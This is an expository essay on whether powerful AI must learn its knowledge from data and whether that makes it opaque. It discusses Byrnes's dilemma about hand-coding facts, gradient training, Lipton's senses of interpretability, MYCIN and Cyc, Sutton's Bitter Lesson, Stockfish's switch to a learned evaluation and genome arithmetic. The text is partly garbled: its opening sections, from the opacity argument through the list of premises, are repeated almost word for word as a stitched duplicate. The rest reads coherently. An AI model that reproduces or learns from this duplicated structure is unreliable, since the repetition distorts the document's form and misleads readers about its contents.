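# Whether powerful AI must learn its knowledge from data, and whether that makes it opaque

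## The argument that capable AI must be opaque

Artificial neural networks, the technology behind today's language models and most other capable AI systems, consist of very large collections of numbers called parameters, or weights. A computer sets these numbers by adjusting them repeatedly to improve the network's output. Anyone with a copy of a network can print every number in it, but people mostly cannot say what a particular number is for, find where the network stores a particular fact, or explain why it gave one answer and not another. Researchers call a system opaque when people cannot inspect its learned contents well enough to say what they represent and why the system acts as it does.

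Opacity is a safety problem because people can judge a system they cannot read only by its behaviour, and it may behave well in tests but badly in situations the testers never tried. *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* (1a3orn, 2023) describes a common view that models are opaque because they are built from giant blocks of automatically adjusted numbers, and that the field should look for other components. Some alignment researchers (people who try to make AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend) doubt that other components would help much. They argue that an AI needs more knowledge to act competently in the world than anyone could write down, so it has to learn that knowledge, and the result is too large and too poorly labelled for people to read. If they are right, a transparent AI will be less capable than an opaque one.

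### Byrnes's dilemma

Steven Byrnes (2025) made the case briefly in *Inscrutability was always inevitable, right?*, replying to a 2022 tweet by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Yudkowsky had doubted that "mortal humans" could secure matrices of billions of "inscrutable" floating-point numbers (decimals as computers store them) against jailbreaks. Jailbreaks are prompts that trick a model into doing what its makers have forbidden. Byrnes found the complaint confusing and asked whether the people who write an AI's source code put facts such as "tires are usually black" into it.

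Suppose they do. Their code would have to cover many kinds of tire, including some that are not black and black ones that don't look black because they are covered in mud. It would also have to cover every other topic. It would be longer and more complicated than any existing program, and Byrnes thinks that alone would make it more or less unreadable to people.

If they do not, the code must define a learning algorithm, a procedure that works out from data that tires are usually black. This procedure may well be short and clear, but so was the one behind GPT-3, the 175-billion-parameter language model that OpenAI released in 2020. GPT-3 was the kind of system Yudkowsky was calling inscrutable.

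Byrnes considered a few changes that might meet the complaint. One was to replace the matrices with a causal graph, a diagram in which each node stands for a quantity and each arrow for the influence of one quantity on another. But if the graph had 175 billion arrows and unnamed nodes, a reader could learn that node 484280985 connects to node 687664334 with weight 0.034 and still understand the model no better. Another was to use fewer numbers. A model with 175,000 parameters might be easier to study, but an average adult knows about 20,000 words. The model would have fewer than nine parameters per word, and it would also need to store knowledge about the things those words name.

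The dilemma doesn't cover every case, because two equally short learning algorithms can store what they learn in very different formats, one easier to read than the other. GPT-3 shows that a clear learning algorithm can produce unreadable content, but not that every clear learning algorithm must. Yudkowsky may have had a more readable design in mind.

### How a network is trained

The contrast between short code and enormous content is easier to see in the training procedure. A language model takes in a piece of text and gives a probability for every token (a word or a fragment of one) that might come next. These probabilities depend on the model's parameters, which start out random. 1a3orn gives 4096 × 512 × 1024 as example dimensions for one block of them, or about 2.1 billion random numbers.

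Training then repeats one cycle. The computer takes a passage from the training data, say "the garage fitted four new black", and runs it through the network. The next word in the passage is "tires", and the network has given that word some probability $p$. The computer scores the prediction with a quantity called the loss:

$$L = -\log p$$

If the network gave "tires" one chance in a thousand, the loss is about 6.9; at even odds it is about 0.7. Next the computer works out, for each parameter $\theta_i$, how the loss would change if that parameter rose very slightly, and moves the parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

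$$\theta_i \leftarrow \theta_i - \eta \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_i}$$

Here $\eta$ is a small number that sets the size of the step. The computer updates all the parameters at once, then repeats the process on more text. GPT-3 was trained on about 300 billion tokens this way.

Programmers have published working versions of the whole procedure in a few hundred lines of code. The code contains nothing about tires, and the same two formulas are used for tires, tax law and French grammar. The network learns a very large number of regularities, meaning patterns in the world that help prediction, and stores them in the final values of its parameters. GPT-3's values take up about 350 gigabytes at two bytes each. A person reading one value per second without sleeping would need about 5,500 years to read them all.

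Nobody decides where in the network a regularity will go. Each training cycle slightly adjusts nearly all the parameters, and each parameter takes part in predictions about unrelated things, so an engineer cannot look up what the network learned about tires in any one place. Wyeth (2025) likewise observes in *Glass box learners want to be black box* that the algorithms for training and running these models are not very complicated, but the finished models are. Wyeth speculates that this holds well beyond neural networks. He expects that a fairly short algorithm for intelligence probably exists, but that it would learn and modify itself until it looked like noise, and he finds it unclear whether starting from a short algorithm would make the result any safer. Part of the reasoning is that a perfectly compressed file looks random, because any visible pattern would allow further compression.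 Today's networks are some way from that limit, since engineers routinely round the weights to a fraction of their original precision and lose little performance.

### The premises

Written out in full, the argument has four premises and two conclusions.

1. Competence across the whole world takes an enormous number of regularities.
2. There are too many of them for people to write by hand, so the system must learn them.
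3. What the system learns arrives without labels, that is, without human-readable names that correctly say what each internal part stands for.
4. People cannot inspect an unlabelled structure of that size.

First conclusion: a capable AI is opaque, whatever its builders make it from.

Second conclusion: transparency costs capability.

No premise mentions neural networks, so the first conclusion is meant to apply to every design. But the argument is limited to AI that has to cope with the world at large. A program that plays chess or sets a thermostat needs far fewer regularities, so premise 1 does not apply to it.

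Some of the premises are more certain than others. Premise 2 depends on how much knowledge competence requires and how fast people can write it down, and it can be checked against a long record of attempts to do so. Premise 3 fails if a system can learn in a vocabulary that people gave it beforehand, or if its concepts match human ones closely enough to be easily named. Premise 4 may be the least settled of the four, but it is hard to rank because "people" has to include people with instruments, and the instruments keep changing.

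## The argument that capable AI must be opaque

Artificial neural networks, the technology behind today's language models and most other capable AI systems, consist of very large collections of numbers called parameters, or weights. A computer sets these numbers by adjusting them repeatedly to improve the network's output. Anyone with a copy of a network can print every number in it, but people mostly cannot say what a particular number is for, find where the network stores a particular fact, or explain why it gave one answer and not another. Researchers call a system opaque when people cannot inspect what it has learned well enough to say what that learning represents and why the system acts as it does.

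Opacity is a safety problem because people can judge a system they cannot read only by its behaviour, and a system that behaves well in tests may behave badly in situations the testers never tried. 1a3orn (2023), in *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices*, reports a common view that neural networks are opaque because they are built from giant blocks of automatically adjusted numbers, and that the field should look for other components. Some alignment researchers (people who try to make AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend) doubt that other components would help much. They argue that an AI needs more knowledge to act competently in the world than anyone could write down, so it has to learn that knowledge, and the result is too large and too poorly labelled for people to read. If they are right, a transparent AI will be less capable than an opaque one.

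### A dilemma about tires

Steven Byrnes made the case briefly in *Inscrutability was always inevitable, right?* (August 2025), a reply to a 2022 tweet by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Yudkowsky had doubted that "mortal humans" could secure matrices of billions of "inscrutable" floating-point numbers (the format in which computers store decimals) against jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into doing what its makers have forbidden. Byrnes's argument depends on whether the people who write an AI's source code put facts such as "tires are usually black" into it.

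Code that described tires in full would have to cover the many kinds of tire, the ones that are not black, and the black ones that stop looking black under mud. Code that spelled out this much detail for every other topic too would be longer and more complicated than any existing program, and Byrnes thinks people would find it more or less unreadable for that reason alone.

If they do not, the code must define a learning algorithm, a procedure that infers from data that tires are usually black. That procedure may well be short and clear, but a short, clear procedure also produced GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter language model from 2020. GPT-3 was the kind of system that Yudkowsky was calling inscrutable.

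Byrnes then considered changes that might answer the complaint. One could replace the matrices with a causal graph, a diagram in which each node represents a quantity and each arrow represents the influence of one quantity on another. But with 175 billion arrows and unlabeled nodes, a reader would learn that node 484280985 connects to node 687664334 with weight 0.034 without understanding what that connection means. One could also use fewer parameters. A model with 175,000 might be easier to study, but an average adult knows about 20,000 words. Covering that vocabulary would leave fewer than nine parameters per word, and the model would also have to store knowledge about the things those words name.

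The dilemma leaves a gap, because two equally short learning algorithms can store what they learn in very different formats, one easier to read than the other. Yudkowsky may have had a design of the more readable kind in mind. GPT-3 proves that a clear learning algorithm can produce unreadable content, but not that every clear learning algorithm must.

### How a network is trained

The contrast between short code and enormous content is clearest in the training procedure. A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a fragment of one) that might come next. These probabilities depend on the model's parameters, which start out random. 1a3orn gives the example of a 4096 × 512 × 1024 block, which contains about 2.1 billion random numbers.

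Training then repeats one cycle. The computer takes a passage from the training data, say "the garage fitted four new black", and runs it through the network. The next word in the passage is "tires", and the network has given that word some probability $p$. The computer scores the prediction with a quantity that engineers call the loss:

$$L = -\log p$$

If the network gave "tires" one chance in a thousand, the loss is about 6.9; at even odds it is about 0.7. Next the computer works out, for each parameter $\theta_i$, how the loss would change if that parameter rose very slightly, and moves the parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

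$$\theta_i \leftarrow \theta_i - \eta \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_i}$$

Here $\eta$ is a small number that sets the step size. The computer updates all the parameters at once, then repeats the process on more text. GPT-3 was trained this way on about 300 billion tokens.

Programmers have published working versions of the whole procedure that run to a few hundred lines. None of those lines is about tires, and the same two formulas serve for tires, tax law and French grammar. The network learns a very large number of regularities, meaning patterns in the world that help prediction, and stores them in the final values of its parameters. GPT-3's values take up about 350 gigabytes at two bytes each. A person reading one value a second, without sleeping, would need about 5,500 years to read them all.

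Nobody decides where in the network a regularity will be stored. Each training cycle adjusts nearly all the parameters, and a single parameter can contribute to predictions about unrelated things, so an engineer can't look up what the network has learned about tires in any one place. Wyeth (2025), in *Glass box learners want to be black box*, draws the same contrast between the algorithms for training and running these models, which are not very complicated, and the finished model, which is. Wyeth expects this to hold beyond neural networks. Wyeth thinks a fairly short algorithm for intelligence is probably possible, but that it would learn and modify itself until it looked like noise, and that it is unclear whether starting from a short algorithm would make the result any safer.

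Wyeth admits that this is speculation. Part of the reasoning is that a perfectly compressed file looks random, because any visible pattern would allow further compression. Engineers routinely round the weights of today's networks to a fraction of their original precision and lose little performance, so these networks are some way from that limit.

### The premises

Written out in full, the argument has four premises and two conclusions.

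1. Competence across the whole world takes an enormous number of regularities.
2. There are too many of them for people to write by hand, so the system must learn them.
3. What the system learns arrives without labels, that is, without human-readable names that correctly say what each internal part stands for.
4. People cannot inspect an unlabelled structure of that size.

First conclusion: a capable AI is opaque, whatever its builders make it from.

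Second conclusion: transparency costs capability.

The first conclusion is meant to cover every AI design, since no premise mentions neural networks. But premise 1 doesn't apply to programs that play chess or run a thermostat, which need far fewer regularities, so the conclusion doesn't cover every task.

Premise 2 depends on how much knowledge a competent system needs and how fast people can write it down. Premise 3 fails if a system can learn in a vocabulary people gave it beforehand, or if its concepts match human ones so closely that people can easily name them. Premise 4 is probably the least stable, since "people" has to include people with instruments, which keep improving.

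The premises also differ from Byrnes's dilemma, in which code written by hand is unreadable too, even though the people who wrote it would have named everything in it. If length alone is enough to make a system opaque, premises 2 and 3 are unnecessary, and the argument could go directly from premise 1 to the first conclusion. Otherwise, a hand-written system would be readable, supposing anyone could finish it, and the argument depends on the claims about learning and labels.

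The second conclusion follows from the first only in a coarse form. If every capable AI is opaque, then a transparent AI is not capable. That is a claim about a threshold. People who say that transparency makes an AI less capable usually mean that each gain in readability takes away some performance, and the four premises do not establish this. A capable AI might become much more readable without losing performance, up to a point beyond which no further gain is possible.

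### What can be transparent

Much of the disagreement comes from people applying "transparent" to different things. It can describe the learning algorithm, the learned content (what the system contains after training), the reasoning on one occasion, or the behaviour. Lipton (2018), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, complained that few writers on interpretability define what they mean by it, and distinguished several senses.

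Lipton uses the term "algorithmic transparency" for transparency of the learning algorithm, which requires more than being able to read the code. A linear model predicts by multiplying each input by a weight and adding up the results. Mathematicians can prove that its training will settle on a unique solution, even for data nobody has seen yet. Deep learning methods worked in practice when Lipton wrote, but no one could guarantee in advance that they would work on a new problem. Although GPT-3's learning algorithm is short, it is therefore arguably not well understood in this sense.

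Two of the senses concern learned content. A model is simulatable if a person can take in the whole model and work through every calculation behind a prediction in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. For example, a node in a decision tree might represent "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". Lipton points out that this requires each input to make sense on its own, which rules out models with anonymous features. Even when features are named, their weights can mislead, as the weight linking vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also has information about old age, infancy and weak immunity.

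These definitions give some support to the phrase "whatever its builders make it from". Lipton argues that linear models, rule lists and decision trees are not inherently readable, and that a long enough rule list or a deep enough tree can be less transparent than a compact neural network. In Lipton's earlier work on clinical records, linear models could approach a neural network's performance only with heavily engineered inputs, which made them less decomposable and so moved the opacity from the model into its inputs. This is only one case in one field, but it is what we would expect from the first conclusion.

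A system's reasoning in a single case can be easy to follow even when its knowledge is vast. A decision tree may have a huge number of nodes, but each prediction follows one short path from the root to a leaf. GPT-3 has no such path, because it uses practically all of its weights for every token. An alternative is to ask for an explanation afterwards, but Lipton warns that such explanations can be plausible and wrong, because the process that produces them may be separate from the one that made the decision. The same may be true of humans, whose brains are not transparent in any of these senses.

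Behaviour is transparent to the extent that people can predict it. Users of a pocket calculator can predict its output without knowing anything about its circuits. But predictions made without knowing what a system has learned can also fail. In an example of Lipton's, a classifier trains on images in which the only orange objects are basketballs, and learns to call anything orange a basketball. It scores well on test images from the same collection. Someone who could read its rule would see the mistake before it mislabelled a pumpkin. Yudkowsky's worry about jailbreaks was about behaviour, while the tire question concerns learned content, so the two were partly discussing different things. The first conclusion is also about learned content, and leaves open whether people could follow the system's reasoning on a given occasion or predict what it will do.

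### Size, missing labels and unfamiliar concepts

Learned content can be hard to read because there is so much of it, because its parts have no names, or because it contains concepts that people do not have. The argument tends to treat these reasons as one, but they occur separately in some familiar objects.

The English Wikipedia has roughly five billion words, and a person reading eight hours a day would need more than a century to get through it. Yet nobody would call it opaque. Anyone can find its information on tires in a minute, because the article is called "Tire" and people wrote it in ordinary language. It is too large to take in as a whole, so it is not simulatable, but it is about as decomposable as anything can be. Its size does still rule out some checks, such as certifying that it contains no false sentences.

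An encyclopedia is an easier case than a program, because its articles hardly affect one another, while a program's parts do. The source code of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, runs to about 40 million lines, with named functions and comments throughout. Thousands of programmers read it, change it and trace its failures to particular lines. But they also miss flaws, including one that let an ordinary user take full control of a machine and stayed in the kernel from 2007 to 2016. So people can inspect a large, well-labeled system piece by piece, but they cannot vouch for it as a whole. "Unreadable" seems too strong a word for such a system, and to that extent Byrnes's hand-written AI would have an advantage over GPT-3. But labels alone would not guarantee that it was safe from jailbreaks.

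The same kernel also exists in compiled form, as the machine instructions that a computer runs. A manufacturer can strip out the names and comments without changing what the program does, so most of the added difficulty in understanding it comes from losing those labels and the structure of the original text. Specialists can still work out what parts of it do, but slowly.

Missing labels are enough to make a system of any size opaque, as long as nobody can restore them. Suppose a causal graph has ten nodes, for the season, rain, a sprinkler, wet pavement and so on, and someone deletes the names. The graph is still fully simulatable, because a person with a pencil can calculate what it will do for any input, but that person would have no idea that it is about rain.

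If a graph has ten unlabelled nodes, somebody can usually work out what they stand for. If node 4 goes up whenever it rains, node 4 is probably rain, and an afternoon of such experiments would recover most of the names. The work grows with the number of nodes. At an hour per label, a million nodes would keep 500 people busy for a year, which is expensive but quite possible. A billion nodes would take 500,000 people. Whether Premise 4 holds therefore depends on how many parts need a name, how long each one takes, and how much of the work a machine can do. The premise also assumes that a network has parts that correspond to single concepts, as the graph does by construction.

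People made all of these objects, so none contains a concept that its readers lack. A scholar from 1700 would face that difficulty on opening the encyclopedia at "Transistor". The label is correct, but the scholar could not use it without first learning a good deal of physics. An AI that finds regularities no human has noticed would put its makers in the same position, with no article to read. People do learn new concepts, so the obstacle is not absolute, but each one takes a course of study, while an ordinary missing label takes an hour. The four premises do not mention this problem. It should grow as AI systems come to know more than people do, and better tools for attaching names would not remove it.

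## Whether the knowledge could be written by hand

Premise 2 is the easiest of the four to check against history, because programmers spent decades attempting what it rules out. From the 1970s on, they wrote down what specialists know about narrow subjects, often successfully. The Cyc project then spent forty years writing down common sense, and its costs and results are the closest thing to a direct test of the premise.

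### Expert systems

An expert system keeps its knowledge as a list of rules and applies them with a separate general-purpose program, the inference engine. MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe and colleagues built at Stanford in the 1970s to advise doctors on bacterial infections, had several hundred rules. In plain English, one of them was:

> IF the organism is gram-positive, AND it is round, AND it grows in chains, THEN it is probably a streptococcus.

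To recommend a drug, the engine works backwards, starting with rules that end in a recommendation and testing their IF parts. If one of those depends on the identity of the organism, the engine tests rules that end in an identity, such as the one above, and prompts the doctor for any missing lab results. A doctor who doubts the recommendation can ask for the reasons and see the rules that led to it.

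In 1979 Victor Yu and colleagues had outside specialists grade treatment plans for meningitis without knowing who had written them. The specialists rated 65% of the plans acceptable for MYCIN, a program built on hand-written rules, against 42.5% to 62.5% for members of Stanford's faculty. Hand-written knowledge can therefore match experts where a few hundred rules cover most cases.

Such programs were useless even slightly outside their subject. Douglas Lenat, who later founded Cyc, liked the example of a skin-disease program that would diagnose a rusty car with measles. The programs were also slow to extend. Engineers interviewed a specialist, turned the answers into rules and ran the program on real cases. Then they took its mistakes back to the specialist, who would remember an exception that had seemed too obvious to mention. Each new rule could also clash with old ones. Edward Feigenbaum,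 a leader of the Stanford work, called this the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck, because the effort of getting knowledge out of people's heads held the systems back.

### Forty years of Cyc

Lenat started Cyc in 1984 to give computers the common sense that expert systems lacked. Lenat (1995), in *CYC*, gave examples of the knowledge the system had to contain. Nobody eats while asleep. People can usually see each other's noses but not each other's hearts. Half a lump of peanut butter is a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table. Books leave such things out because readers would find them confusing or insulting.

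Lenat chose to write all this by hand because he thought learning could not begin without it. To tell which kind of pen is meant in "the box is in the pen", a reader has to know roughly how big boxes and pens are, and he believed statistics about words would never supply that knowledge. He planned for people to write the first million rules and for the program to take over from the mid-1990s, learning more by reading. By 1995 the team had put in 100 person-years of work and entered about a million rules, using about 100,000 concepts. Lenat still had high hopes that machine learning would take off over the next ten years.

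In *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (2023), written shortly before Lenat's death, he and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus reported that the finished system contained tens of millions of hand-written assertions and had taken 2,000 person-years to build. To find missing knowledge, Cyc's staff had searched random texts for places where the writer relied on the reader's common sense. A sentence about leading a horse into a barn "while its head was still wet" makes sense only to someone who knows that horses have heads and barns don't. A staff member would write that down, generalise it to "animals have heads", and then add that an animal has only one, keeps it for life and shares it with no other animal.

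Lenat and Marcus also worked through an example of how Cyc reasons. A person sees their daughter take her first step, and the question is whether the person is smiling. Six rules are enough to answer it:

- A daughter is one of a person's children.
- People love their children.
- Anyone who sees an event knows who did it and what they did.
- A first step is a significant accomplishment.
- People are happy to learn that someone they love has accomplished something significant.
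- People smile when something makes them happy.

To show that a person is smiling, Cyc assumes the opposite and combines rules two at a time until it reaches a contradiction. The result is a strong argument rather than a proof, because every rule has exceptions.

Deduction of this kind reduces the number of regularities people must write down. Lenat and Marcus pointed out that it would take on the order of a hundred million rules to record that no moose is a mouse, and so on for every pair among the 10,000 most common kinds of living thing. Cyc's staff instead gave it the standard biological classification and one rule: assume that two groups do not overlap unless one contains the other. Lenat and Marcus estimated that without generalisations like that, the work would have taken a trillion person-hours instead of a few million. So premise 2 must rest on the number of rules that remain after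 people have generalised as far as they can, not on the number of facts a competent system must know.

Cyc's team also had to write reasoning programs, not just facts. Its general-purpose reasoner was so slow that more than a million consecutive queries to it timed out, and the team eventually switched it off. They replaced it with over 1,100 specialised reasoners, including one for balancing chemical equations. Cycorp, the company behind Cyc, also found that larger teams generally got less done in total.

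*Cyc*, Yuxi Liu's 2025 obituary for the project, puts the totals at 30 million rules and 200 million dollars, or nearly seven dollars a rule. These totals and Lenat's earlier figures allow a rough check on whether the program ever began to teach itself. The team averaged 10,000 rules per person-year up to 1995 and about 15,000 over the whole project. Lenat warned against reading much into the number of rules, because a team can inflate it by generalising less. But if Cyc had learned to read, one would expect the rate to rise a hundredfold or more, and nothing like that happened.

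Cyc did some useful work. According to MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years' Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016), it flagged a possible case of insider dealing by inferring from an old organisational chart that two people must know each other because they had sat next to each other. In a project with the Cleveland Clinic, it looked for chains of cause and effect that might link a patient's mutation to a disease, such as a ten-step route from one gene to early osteoporosis. But Lenat and Marcus conceded that its knowledge was often not broad or deep enough, that it was often too slow, and that it handled English less well than ChatGPT. Liu finds no evidence that it had general intelligence. The physicist and software maker Stephen Wolfram admired the project but never managed to use it. In *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World* (2023), he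 wrote that its main lesson was that logic alone is too weak a framework for capturing the world. If Wolfram is right, some of Cyc's failure was due to the format rather than to writing the knowledge by hand.

The argument for the whole effort also turned out to be wrong. Language models learned from raw text which kind of pen can hold a box, without starting from any hand-written common sense. In 2023 Lenat and Marcus reported that ChatGPT still failed a question about whether Vladimir Putin believes cats can breathe, and they said this was because nobody bothers to write such things down. Current models answer questions like that easily.

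Cyc was, however, as transparent as its makers promised. It could list every step behind an answer and the source of every rule it had used. Reading all 30 million rules at ten seconds each would take one person about 40 working years, but the reader could make sense of each rule. That counts against Byrnes's view that a hand-written AI would be about as unreadable as a trained one.

### The Bitter Lesson

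Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (the branch of AI in which systems learn by trial, error and reward), thinks Cyc's failure fits a pattern and wasn't just bad luck. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he argued that AI researchers keep building their own knowledge into their systems, and that this always helps at first but progress then levels off. The breakthrough, he wrote, eventually comes from general methods that use more computation, and he named two of them, search and learning.

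Sutton's main reason was the falling price of computing. With a fixed amount of computing, a researcher can improve a system only by adding knowledge. But the amount available grows enormously over a period slightly longer than a typical project, and methods that can use the increase overtake those that can't. Sutton granted that a system could in principle combine built-in knowledge with the ability to use more computing. In practice, he thought, working on one leaves less time for the other, researchers become attached to their approach, and built-in knowledge complicates a program in ways that make it harder to scale. He also argued that the contents of minds are endlessly complex, so people should build in only the methods for discovering them.

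He drew his evidence from the history of four fields. In 1997 a chess program built on massive search beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode an understanding of the game. The same happened in Go twenty years later, with programs that also learned by playing against themselves. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat systems that drew on knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract, and neural networks later relied even less on such knowledge. In computer vision, neural networks replaced hand-designed detectors for edges and shapes.

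This is a good record, but Sutton picked the cases, and all of them are games or perception, where systems are easy to score and therefore to train. The chess example is also weaker than it seems, because IBM's Deep Blue, which won in 1997, judged positions with thousands of features that people had designed. Its search built on this hand-written knowledge rather than replacing it, and, as Sutton noted, learning played little part in the victory. Search also creates less opacity than learning, because it can use any amount of computation without leaving anything to decipher, while learning leaves a trained network.

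Language models make the lesson harder to apply. In a September 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, published as *Richard Sutton*, Sutton called it an interesting question whether language models are an example of the lesson. He said they use massive computation but are also a way of putting in large amounts of human knowledge, and he expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them. Patel suggested that such systems could start from a language model. Sutton replied that starting from human knowledge never has to be bad, but that in practice "it has always turned out to be bad".

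His position has changed little since. In a lecture at MIT in May 2026, he presented language models as both an example of the lesson and a counterexample to it, according to The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026). In Sequoia Capital's podcast episode *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he explained that they support the lesson by showing how far scaling can go, and may support it again when the finite supply of human text holds them back. He also said that prior knowledge and learning "should be friends".

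People wrote the text that a language model learns from, but nobody wrote the rules that the network extracted from it. Sutton disagrees with the field about where a system should get its data, but both sides want the system to work out the content for itself, so premise 2 stands whichever side is right. Sutton's proposed design, OaK, would start with nothing specific to the world, and he imagines that the core of an AI might take five pages of code. He said at MIT that he could not yet show OaK working at large scale, because networks that learn continually still tend to forget what they knew or lose the ability to learn. Even if OaK works, reading those five pages would reveal no more about what the system had learned than reading GPT-3's short training code does.

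### Stockfish replaces its evaluation

Few systems allow a direct comparison of hand-written and learned knowledge, because the learned version usually differs in many other ways. The chess engine Stockfish is an exception. Its developers replaced one hand-written component with a learned one, kept the rest, and played tens of thousands of games to compare the two versions.

The chess engine Stockfish looks ahead through possible moves and replies, and scores the positions it reaches with a function called the evaluation. Until 2020, people wrote this function by hand. It added up terms for things chess players talk about, such as material, king safety, mobility and passed pawns, and users could print the terms to see which ones had produced a score. Volunteers improved it for years by testing each change over thousands of games.

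The replacement, NNUE (short for "efficiently updatable neural network", with the letters reversed), takes in little more than which pieces stand on which squares. The first version had about ten million parameters. Developers trained it on millions of positions, scored by searching a moderate number of moves ahead. For the early networks, those scores came from Stockfish's own searches, so the hand-written evaluation helped train the network that replaced it. The network runs fast enough because a move changes only a few of its inputs, and the program recomputes only the parts that depend on them.

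Chess players measure strength in Elo points. If one side scores a fraction $s$ of the available points, with a draw counting as half, its lead is

$$D = 400 \log_{10} \frac{s}{1-s}$$

Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* (6 August 2020) reports a main test of 60,000 fast games between the version with the network and the version without it. The version with the network won 24,193, lost 8,543 and drew the rest, for a score of 63%, or a lead of about 93 Elo points. In a test of 40,000 games with more time and eight processor threads, its lead was 89 points. It won even though, according to the Chessprogramming wiki, the network roughly halved the speed of the search. Larry Kaufman, who co-developed the rival engine Komodo, guessed in the forum thread *Stockfish 12 has arrived!* (2020) that the old version would need three to four times the speed to catch up.

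The developers kept the old evaluation for three more years, partly because they hoped it would give them ideas for new inputs to the network, but it didn't. By 2023 Stockfish used it only for lopsided positions, where speed mattered more than accuracy. They deleted it in July of that year, which removed about a quarter of the program's code. Stockfish's *Remove classical evaluation* reports that in three tests of 100,000 games each, removing it weakened the program by about two Elo points.

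In a passage of their wiki that a Lichess user copied into *SF wiki exploration*, the developers describe the old evaluation as about 250 points weaker than the network, which means the network would score about 81% against it. The gap grew from 90 points to 250 while the developers improved the network and left the old code frozen, so its growth is poor evidence that hand-written knowledge had reached a ceiling. The 90-point gap of August 2020 is the fairer measure because it compares an evaluation tuned for years with a new network.

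Stockfish's hand-written evaluation was also strong. In the thread *Stockfish removes classical evaluation*, a user who ran Stockfish 16 without its network estimated that it still ranked among the top 14 or 15 engines. Programs at that level beat every human player, so the chess knowledge people had written down, combined with search, was enough to surpass human play. Chess is a narrow subject, outside the scope of premise 1, and people have been putting chess knowledge into words for centuries. If learning works better than hand-writing even there, its advantage should be larger in areas where people have written down less.

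### Knowledge that people cannot put into words

Stockfish's developers could name what they were looking for, but people cannot always do this. The philosopher Michael Polanyi argued in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that people know more than they can tell. For example, they can recognise a face among thousands without being able to say how. Lenat and Marcus conceded something similar in passing when they doubted that English could express what a cat looks like or how to use a can opener. Interviewing a specialist for longer will not help if the specialist cannot state the rule.

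Somebody else may be able to state what a skilled person can't explain. Polanyi's example was cycling. Riders stay up by turning the handlebars towards the side they are falling to, and for a given tilt the curve they need depends on the square of their speed. Hardly any cyclist knows this, and Polanyi's point was that knowing it would not teach anyone to ride. But an engineer could put the formula into a robot. So when a skilled person can't explain a skill, that is weak evidence that nobody can write it down. The evidence from vision is stronger, because researchers studied the problem from the outside for decades, and none of the rules they wrote for recognising cats work nearly as well as a trained network.

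Designers can also build in knowledge without stating it as a rule. In a convolutional network, the standard design for images through most of the 2010s, the same small group of weights is applied to every part of the picture, so the network does not have to learn separately that a cat in the left corner looks like a cat in the right one. Sutton accepts this much, and lists convolution and "certain kinds of invariances" among the few things that modern vision systems build in. Convolution greatly reduces how much the network has to learn, but it includes no knowledge of what a cat looks like.

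### What animals are born with

One objection is that animals know a good deal before they have had any chance to learn. A colt, for example, can walk within hours of birth. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in *A Critique of Pure Learning* (2019) that most animal behaviour comes from wiring laid down by the genome, and that AI researchers overrate learning. Marcus had made a related case in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018), where he wanted AI systems to start with ways of representing objects, places, causes and enduring individuals. He also noted that AlphaZero, the DeepMind program known for teaching itself chess and Go, had started with a form of tree search that people designed.

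Zador also gave the arithmetic that limits the objection. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, each one of four, so it can hold at most

$$3 \times 10^9 \times 2 \text{ bits} = 6 \times 10^9 \text{ bits}$$

or about 750 megabytes. The brain has around $10^{11}$ neurons with at least a thousand connections each. Picking one neuron out of $10^{11}$ takes about 37 bits, so a full list of the connections would take

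$$10^{11} \times 10^3 \times 37 \text{ bits} = 3.7 \times 10^{15} \text{ bits}$$

That is about 600,000 times what the genome can hold. The genome cannot list the connections, so it must contain rules for growing them, and experience has to supply much of the detail. Even GPT-3's weights take up over 450 times as much space as a genome. The comparison is loose, since neither a brain nor a network needs every connection to be exact, but the gap is so large that the conclusion would hold even if the estimate were far off. The genome also holds nothing about tires, which are too recent to have shaped it.

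The same arithmetic raises a problem for premise 2. Thirty million rules at only 25 bytes each would also fill 750 megabytes, so Cyc's staff typed roughly as much as a genome can hold, and probably more. People can't write an inborn mind by hand because they don't know what to type, not because there is too much to type. Evolution found it by trying variations over hundreds of millions of years, and biologists still can't interpret most of the result. If the genome counts as built-in knowledge, nobody wrote or labelled that knowledge.

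### Where the human work went

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton within days in a post, *A Better Lesson* (2019). He objected that human effort was still needed. People designed the convolutional layers that make vision networks work, choose a new architecture for each kind of problem, and collect and label the training data. Brooks argued that comparisons between methods should count everything a method requires, including this human ingenuity. He also doubted that computing would keep getting cheaper at the same rate.

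Khurram Javed, who founded a company with Sutton to build continually learning agents, offered some support for this on the Sequoia podcast. He argued that labs using artificial training data still need human expertise, because engineers have to decide which data is good. Feigenbaum's bottleneck seems to have moved from writing rules to choosing examples. Javed sees this need for expertise as a reason to let systems learn from their own experience.

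Brooks is right about the history, but his point is a weaker objection to the argument for opacity, because the parts that people still design are mostly small. A person can describe an architecture in a few pages and read any training example, but cannot learn from either what a particular weight stands for after training.

### Impossible, or only a bad bargain

The word "must" in premise 2 could mean that writing the knowledge by hand is impossible, or only that it has always taken more work than learning it from data and produced worse results. The history of AI supports the weaker claim well. Learned systems have overtaken hand-written ones in speech, vision, language and chess, despite the hand-written systems' long head start.

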